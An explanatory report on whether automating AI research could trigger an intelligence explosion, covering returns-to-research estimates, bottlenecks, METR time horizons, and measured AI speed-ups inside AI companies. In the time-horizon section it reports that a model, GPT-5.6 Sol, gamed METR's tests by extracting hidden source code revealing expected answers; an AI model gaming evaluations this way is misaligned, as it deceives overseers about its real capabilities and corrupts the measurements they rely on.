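Most models of an intelligence explosion build on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, the pace of discovery depends on the number of researchers and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find. Ideas do seem to get harder to find, so progress would slow if the number of researchers stayed fixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that fields from computer hardware to drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress.

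AI research may be different because its product can join its workforce. When researchers halve the computing power needed to run an AI model, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and each copy can do research. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work anyone has done on the problem so far. Suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. The next doubling of efficiency then takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much work as the last one, because the easiest ideas have gone. But the workforce is now twice as large. Dividing the work by the workforce gives:

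length of the next doubling = 2<sup>(1/*r* − 1)</sup> × length of the last

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If *r* is 2, the next three take about 0.71, 0.50 and 0.35 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into less than three and a half years. If *r* is 0.5, the next three take 2, 4 and 8 years, so progress continues but keeps slowing. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year. Good's explosion therefore needs *r* greater than 1.

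Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. Something would stop the process first, as crowding eventually stops a population from growing, but the process could go a long way before then. In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse very roughly estimate that training a language model takes 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses by adulthood. By that measure, software could double in efficiency about 17 times before language models learned as efficiently as people.

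### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the rate at which software improved by the rate at which research effort grew. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that each year AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two figures gives an *r* of 1.07. His main evidence on efficiency is the rate of decline in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions.

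Earlier estimates used other fields and measures. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) compared doubling times with the growth of research inputs in several areas of software. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) based its estimate on computer vision. *Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil and colleagues, 2024) had its best data for computer chess. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. The last column of the table applies the formula above to each result.

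| Estimate | Field | Central *r* | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1–4 | 0.59–1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
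| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. Google DeepMind's researchers, who had little evidence beyond the chess figure, wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that the evidence was not conclusive and that developers should prepare for an explosion anyway. The newer figures hardly change that judgement, because they come from a small group of people who often work together and they measure slightly different things. Most measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can run one.

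Chan and 21 co-authors, including Hinton, Eth, Davidson and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, used Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how fast progress would become if AI did all AI research and nothing else slowed it down. They start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is ten times faster than today, so a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks. One generous input implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by about 2.6. Ord and Tadepalli assume that it at most doubles the pace, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If it exactly doubled the pace and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

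The true *r* may be lower than these estimates because software improved while computing power was also growing very fast, and some improvements pay off only at great scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computing power. If the supply of chips stopped growing, such gains might stop too. The true *r* could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to more copies of a worse one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If talent matters more than numbers, a smarter AI would speed up research by more than the simple model predicts.

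*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work. It measures AI's abilities with an index from the research group Epoch AI. Raising the index by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, so the loop sustains itself only if each one-point gain makes research at least about 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the paper estimates that the gain in productivity per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the figure has been rising. The 15% threshold assumes that the paper's counterpart of *r* is 1. If it were 1.9, the threshold would be about 8%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself.

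Small changes in uncertain inputs thus change the models' prediction from a fizzle to an explosion. The models are useful because they give the exact condition for an explosion and show what to measure, but they cannot establish that the condition holds. AI companies hold much of the relevant data privately, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much the companies spend on running AI to do research. Even perfect records would leave some doubt, because no finite period of rising returns proves that the rise will continue, as Ord shows.

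### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the argument from AI research to technology in general, and then to industry. They conclude that if companies keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down, the world is more likely than not to see a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.

They begin with research effort, which grows by about 4% a year among human researchers. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips available to run such models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends increase the AI workforce about 25-fold a year. At first this makes little difference, because AI contributes only a small part of total research effort. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, which they expect within two decades and perhaps much sooner, total research effort grows almost as fast as the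 AI workforce.

Ten times the technological progress takes far more than ten times the research effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort would have to rise 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own development, yet research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the growth in the conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger.

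The estimate therefore does not depend on *r* being greater than 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a self-sustaining software loop only about even odds, and expect a century of progress in a decade even without it. The estimate's weaker point is the assumption that a ten-million-fold increase in AI labour would have the same effect as that many times more researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested their models of research on growth rates of a few per cent a year, and that the models may not apply to increases this large.

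Industry comes last. In the past, machines always needed people to build and run them, so the supply of workers limited production however many machines a country had. Robots that could mine, build factories and assemble more robots would remove that limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could then double every few years or even every few months. They see plenty of room for this growth, since people produce only about 0.01% as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight. They accept that growth would start gradually, because people would have to help build the first robots.

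To show what such a pace would mean, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Because people and institutions would not speed up to match, the effect would be like living through the real century while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

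### What could hold it back

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu ask in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If it easily can, an explosion driven by software alone is at least possible. If it cannot, the supply of chips limits research however many of these systems there are. The answer seems to depend on how large the experiments must be. If they have to grow in step with the biggest training runs, the limited data suggest that no such explosion can happen. They may not have to, because developers can already predict some results at large scale from very small tests,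 but nobody knows how far that method will work.

Economists have a more general version of this objection. William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did when the composer wrote it, so music becomes relatively expensive as factories improve. When a product needs several kinds of work, the kind that improves least comes to make up most of the cost and limits total output. In research, the slow part might be judging which questions matter, running a clinical trial or waiting for a machine part.

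This limit is looser when people can rearrange the work more easily. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of research tasks at no cost and human researchers do the rest at their old speed. If every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise at most tenfold. But researchers might rely more on whatever AI has made cheap, for example by running thousands of simulations to choose one experiment. At Tadepalli's baseline value for this kind of substitution, output can rise to about 370 times its original level. At the highest value he considers plausible, it can rise to more than 700,000 times that level. Economists have only loose estimates of how easily research tasks can be substituted, so arguments from bottlenecks are hard to assess.

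The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli's explosion requires AI to keep taking over tasks that only people can do and to keep getting cheaper to run, both quickly enough. If AI takes over more tasks without getting cheaper to run, the same chips have to cover more work. He estimates that AI is probably taking over tasks fast enough, since each doubling in the length of task it can handle removes about 60% of the work still left to people. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs come from past data that are too noisy to support one. His more robust finding is that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since it was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of cases. Better data on efficiency would help forecasters most, because an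 explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to the bottleneck argument that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not set the pace. Mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance by a century's worth of progress while particle physics stood still. This reply is fair if progress means the number of important discoveries, but it works less well for a new drug or power station, which can't be finished until every step is done. Mathematics could therefore make a century of progress in a decade even if medicine did not. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson and three colleagues, 2026) offers a different reply. It finds that if AI sped up research on chips as well as software, and took over tasks fast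 enough, growth could in principle explode even though some tasks remained hard to automate.

Time may be the hardest constraint to overcome. AI improves in rounds, in which developers design a system, train it and use it to work on the next one, whereas the formula for *r* treats improvement as continuous. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that however much each round achieves, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. In the example with *r* at 2, the fifth doubling takes three months, and a large training run can already take that long. Beyond that point, developers would need to improve systems without long training runs or get more than one doubling from each run.

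Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI took over the work and the rounds got shorter, then settle into a steady but much faster exponential, and finally level off. This is much less dramatic than a singularity, but it could still be dangerous. A few months' lead over rivals would give a company a much larger advantage in capability than it does today. Bostrom worried about this situation.

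Thorstad, whose model of existential risk cast doubt on the value of reducing it, is also a prominent critic of the explosion hypothesis. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), among other works, for the view that the premises about accelerating growth lack support. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that there are good reasons to expect the opposite, since ideas get harder to find, some part of research will become a bottleneck, and energy and materials are finite. He adds that intelligence seems to rise slowly even when its inputs grow very fast. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in rating.

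The first of these reasons is already part of the model, since *r* measures progress after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. The chess example depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. This doesn't help either side much, because a claim that intelligence is exploding also depends on the choice of scale. Thorstad's case is strongest against the idea that machine intelligence will keep accelerating until it is far beyond the human level. A tenfold speed-up lasting a few years would require much less sustained acceleration, and would still leave governments very little time.

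### Slow adoption and the economy so far

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the main limit on how fast AI changes the economy lies outside AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Adoption can go only as fast as people change their habits, firms reorganise and regulators gain confidence. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, about forty years after the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower in fields such as medicine, where errors can kill.

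History offers this view some support. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) finds no true singularity among writing, the printing press, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. Each disrupted society, but people eventually made the change governable with new laws and institutions. He still compares AI's worst risks to those of nuclear weapons. He proposes judging whether AI fits the old pattern partly by whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. We cannot tell in advance from history which will happen. Societies had decades to get used to printing, and those who expect an explosion doubt that there will be as much time to adjust to AI.

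The adoption argument also applies better to the economy than to AI research. AI companies use their own systems as soon as they work, often before anyone outside knows about them, so the loop that *r* describes can run even if hospitals and factories don't change how they work. Slow adoption can also delay defences more than threats. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps to design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture and ship a vaccine, then inject it into one person at a time.

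The Second Thoughts post says that regulation, worries about jobs and other bottlenecks will slow AI down, but only "for a while". In its scenario, ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and build copies of themselves. By 2075 there are ten trillion, with no workers to displace and no permits to obtain. The scenario shows that human institutions need not slow every kind of growth for ever. But it assumes robots that can run an entire industry without people, which is the hardest part, and even this post does not predict upheaval within the next few years.

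Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if AI research accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues describe such a case, in which AI gets better quickly at work a computer can check, such as improving algorithms, mathematics and much of programming, but more slowly at everything else. In that case, anyone who waited for a jump in GDP before taking the risks seriously might see it only after AI had become very capable at hacking or designing its successors.

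So far, AI's measured effect on the economy is small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. GDP probably misses part of the benefit, because people value chatbots at far more than they pay for them. These results are evidence against predictions that current systems would quickly transform the economy, but weaker evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect that transformation only when AI contributes about as much to research as all human researchers together.

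## How fast AI is improving and how far it speeds up its own development

Whether AI progress can become self-reinforcing depends on quantities that people can at least partly measure. Researchers have tracked AI's performance on set tasks and found strong evidence of rapid improvement. They know less about how much AI already speeds up AI development, because most of the data belong to the companies doing that work.

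### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and their risks, produces the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50%, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays experienced programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt most of the tasks, then averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI system attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success at any task length, and reads the 50% horizon from that curve.

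The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. It does not mean that an AI works unattended for 12 hours, since AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Nor does it mean that AI can do half of everything a person does in 12 hours, because most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or computer security, and each comes with full instructions and a clear test of success. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer, because someone who already knew the code would be quicker. Results also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

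In METR's original data, published in March 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or just over four months. Some of this change came from the new tasks, since the old set gives 165 days for the same period. The new tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the growth between them look faster. But progress has also sped up. On both sets of tasks, the doubling time is shorter since 2023 than since 2019, and it is shorter still since 2024, at 89 days on the new tasks.

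Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the Anthropic Institute, illustrates the trend with three Claude models. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks that take people about an hour and a half, though METR's January figure for that model was one hour. A year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks.

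Projections from such a line depend heavily on the assumptions. Starting from 12 hours in early 2026, a four-month doubling time gives 96 hours a year later, or about two and a half working weeks. A seven-month doubling time gives 39 hours, or about one working week. The 12-hour starting point is also uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The table shows the result for each combination of assumptions.

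| Horizon in early 2026 | A year later, doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (low end) | 16 hours | 40 hours | 87 hours |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 39 hours | 96 hours | 209 hours |
| 66 hours (high end) | 217 hours | 528 hours | 1,150 hours |

Over a single year, the starting point affects a forecast more than whether the doubling time is four months or seven. The high starting value is 13 times the low one, while the two doubling times produce results only 2.4 times apart after a year and take almost three years to produce a 13-fold gap. A forecast for 2027 therefore depends mostly on how well METR measured one model, and a forecast for 2029 depends mostly on the doubling time.

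METR's measurements of the newest models are poor because it has few tasks hard enough for them. Only 31 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and estimated the times for the rest. It treats any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Cheating adds to the problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited flaws in the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts such attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes, and METR endorses none of these figures.

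The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons changed much more. For example, accounting for people who tried a task and failed raises them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower.

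Doubling the time horizon may also take a larger gain in ability at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI passed the 30-minute mark some time ago and its horizon has kept doubling since, so its underlying ability has probably been rising faster than it appears on the plot.

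An intelligence explosion would eventually bend the line upwards, with each doubling taking less time than the last. For the years up to March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data much better than a hyperbola. The shorter doubling times of recent years could be the start of a bend or a single change of pace, and the data so far cannot distinguish the two. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicts that the pace will drop again in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training rewards success. Developers could increase spending on this method very quickly while it took up a small part of their computing budgets, but not once it takes up a large part.

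No such slowdown was visible by November 2026, when METR published another update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the update's title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

### What the tests miss

AI has improved as quickly on other tests. SWE-bench tests whether an AI can fix a real piece of software, given a real bug report. Within two years, the best scores rose from a few per cent to about as high as the test allows. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score 15 months later. Both tests are now of little use for tracking progress, because the best scores cannot rise much further.

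Open problems in mathematics do not run out in this way. Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in 2026 AI helped settle one that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and the Lean community certified the proof as correct. These results are hard to dismiss as a product of test design, since nobody created the problems for AI and nobody knew the answers.

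But reinforcement learning works best on problems like these, where a computer can check the answer, because training depends on finding out immediately which attempts succeeded. It is harder to apply to work whose quality shows only later or is a matter of opinion, such as choosing a new research direction.

In its November update, METR tried to measure some of this work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who expects AI to transform the economy slowly, welcomed the change of approach and was not surprised by the result. In TASTE, a test built by Anthropic, the task is to pick the better of two proposals for safety research. Experienced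 researchers agree with the test's answers about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks such gaps make time horizons nearly worthless as evidence about transformative AI. In most of METR's tasks, there are no competitors or collaborators, resources are plentiful and mistakes have minor consequences. He also objects that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group. METR accepts much of the first criticism. It has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge all of its work than when a program checks the result.

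These objections are reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do a day and a half of an employee's work. They are weaker objections to the trend, because the tasks had the same faults in 2024, when AI was far worse at them. METR has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels. Software, which AI research depends on, is one of the fields the tests fit best.

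### Inside the companies

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. The share had been a few per cent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Coding is also only part of the work, and some of the new code does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. For example, in April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them, but the company would hardly have had an engineer work on them for that long. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argues that the figure is still informative.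 He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have at least doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree.

The Institute's report also covers research, where Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These multiples depend on how inefficient the original code was, so nobody should expect the same gain in a real training run. Comparing the models with each other is fairer, since they all started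 from the same code.

In another project, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers first measured how well the weak supervisor did on its own and how well the strong model did when it learned from correct answers. In about a week, two people found methods that closed 23% of the gap between these scores, while the agents closed 97%. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, sharing their findings as they went. They worked a combined 800 hours, roughly ten times what two people work in a week, and the computing cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the winning method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The project is good evidence that agents can search for solutions to a well-defined problem at low cost, but weaker evidence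 that they can find the right problem to work on.

Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using real research sessions from early 2026. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the session up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the answer was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April.

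The choice of moments favors the models, because a researcher who has just made a mistake is easy to beat. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, Claude would win 42% of the time, the average of 64% and 20%. It would win more than half the time only if more than about two-thirds of researchers' choices were mistakes. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both models faced the same moments. It shows that Claude is improving at catching errors, but not that it would do better than researchers if it made all the decisions.

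OpenAI's research organisation gets 3.1 days of work from agents for every day of human work, according to company figures reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026). At the start of the year, the median researcher made modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. Researchers would probably not use this much AI if it didn't help them, but the figures don't show how much it helps, because a day of an agent's work may be worth far more or far less than a day of a person's.

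### Trials and surveys

The best reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them faster. Their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points.

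METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original group, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits the estimate is 4% less time, again with an interval that includes no effect. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The study therefore lost the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, and this problem will grow as AI improves in any trial that makes people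 work without it.

Surveys avoid this problem but rely on the kind of impressions that the first trial showed to be unreliable. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. When METR asked about speed instead, the median was 3 times, perhaps because AI leads people to take on quick jobs that matter less. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

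Anthropic's estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey, used in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR thought that survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

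The 2025 trial tested tools from before agents could work for hours alone, on projects that the developers knew far better than the AI did. Anthropic's staff use the newest models, often for jobs suited to them, so the trial isn't a good reason to dismiss the company's figures for 2026. But it does show that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all, so a self-reported fourfold gain can't be taken at face value. The outside evidence supports only the conclusion that AI probably made skilled programmers faster by early 2026, and no trial has measured the gain well.

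### Can AI choose the right experiments?

Faster coding will speed up research only so far if people still have to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), from P-Zero Research, tested that skill separately from coding. It gave 20 models eight research problems of the kind AI developers work on, such as selecting data to train a language model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one every time, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, tried the problems under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

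The score is the computing time the expert needs to reach a result divided by the time the model needs to reach the same result, so a model that needs half as much scores 2. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person. The best models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every three months since.

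Jaffe and Sherburn find much slower progress when they ignore computing time and compare the quality of the final results. By that measure, models have improved at a steady rate since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months. The two findings are compatible. If results improve quickly at first and then level off, a slightly better researcher can match the expert's final result in much less time without ending up far ahead. The faster trend is the relevant one if the supply of chips for experiments limits AI research, because using chips twice as efficiently is as good as having twice as many. The slower trend is a better guide if research needs results that nobody could reach by working longer with known methods.

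So far the models have stayed close to known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' solutions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. Most combined or adjusted existing techniques. The human experts' solutions contained nothing new either, so the problems may not require invention. The models also had a clear score to aim for, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, the two models they tested did about half as well, although with so few problems this could be chance. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely ran an experiment twice, whereas the strongest human researchers checked how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that.

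TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose which problem to work on. The Institute argues in its report that this skill may matter less than it seems, because great new ideas in AI come years apart and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, even a Claude that never acquires good judgement would speed up research a great deal by doing everything else. That is plausible for the near future, but a process made only of small improvements could run out of them, and the speed of progress would then depend on the rare large ideas.

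### Has AI progress itself sped up?

If AI helps to build better AI, models should be improving faster than before. METR looked for this effect during an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic and published its report on 5 November 2026. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, which combines many test results into one measure of capability. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Allowing for other sources of error, METR thinks the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, at least on work that is easy to measure.

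The finding depends partly on three models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi notes that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. The internal models rule that out. They also surprised some specialists, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times this year.

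METR's explanation for the speed-up is harder to assess. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubts they could have sustained it for so long. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, as Rodriguez reports. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind this estimate from the public version, including much of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He may be right, but without those details outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for the most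 important number in the report.

METR also asked staff how much AI helped them. Those who used the best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Progress had only doubled, so the staff probably overestimated the benefit, and research probably also depends largely on things that AI does not speed up. The 2025 trial showed that self-reports can be unreliable, and experiments still have to wait for chips no matter how quickly someone writes the code.

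Taken with TasteVal, the report makes a fairly strong case that something changed in late 2025. The two studies use different methods, and P-Zero Research found an acceleration without using Anthropic's private data. They are not fully independent, though, because many of the models in TasteVal are Anthropic's. A doubled pace is also far from proving that the process sustains itself. AI could give researchers only one large boost, and the first year would still look much like the first year of an intelligence explosion. People still direct the work at Anthropic, and McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

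### Three futures

Favaro and Clark describe three ways in which things could go from here.

In the first scenario, AI stops improving so quickly, but people put the existing systems to use everywhere. Progress may slow because more data and computing power cannot produce good judgement, or because the world runs short of chips and electricity. The existing systems would still change people's lives. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security programme, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, faster than people could repair them. Favaro and Clark think this scenario is unlikely because none of the abilities they can measure has begun to level off. That is weak evidence, since growth that will eventually level off looks exponential in its early stages. METR declines to fit a curve that levels off to its time horizons because tiny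 differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

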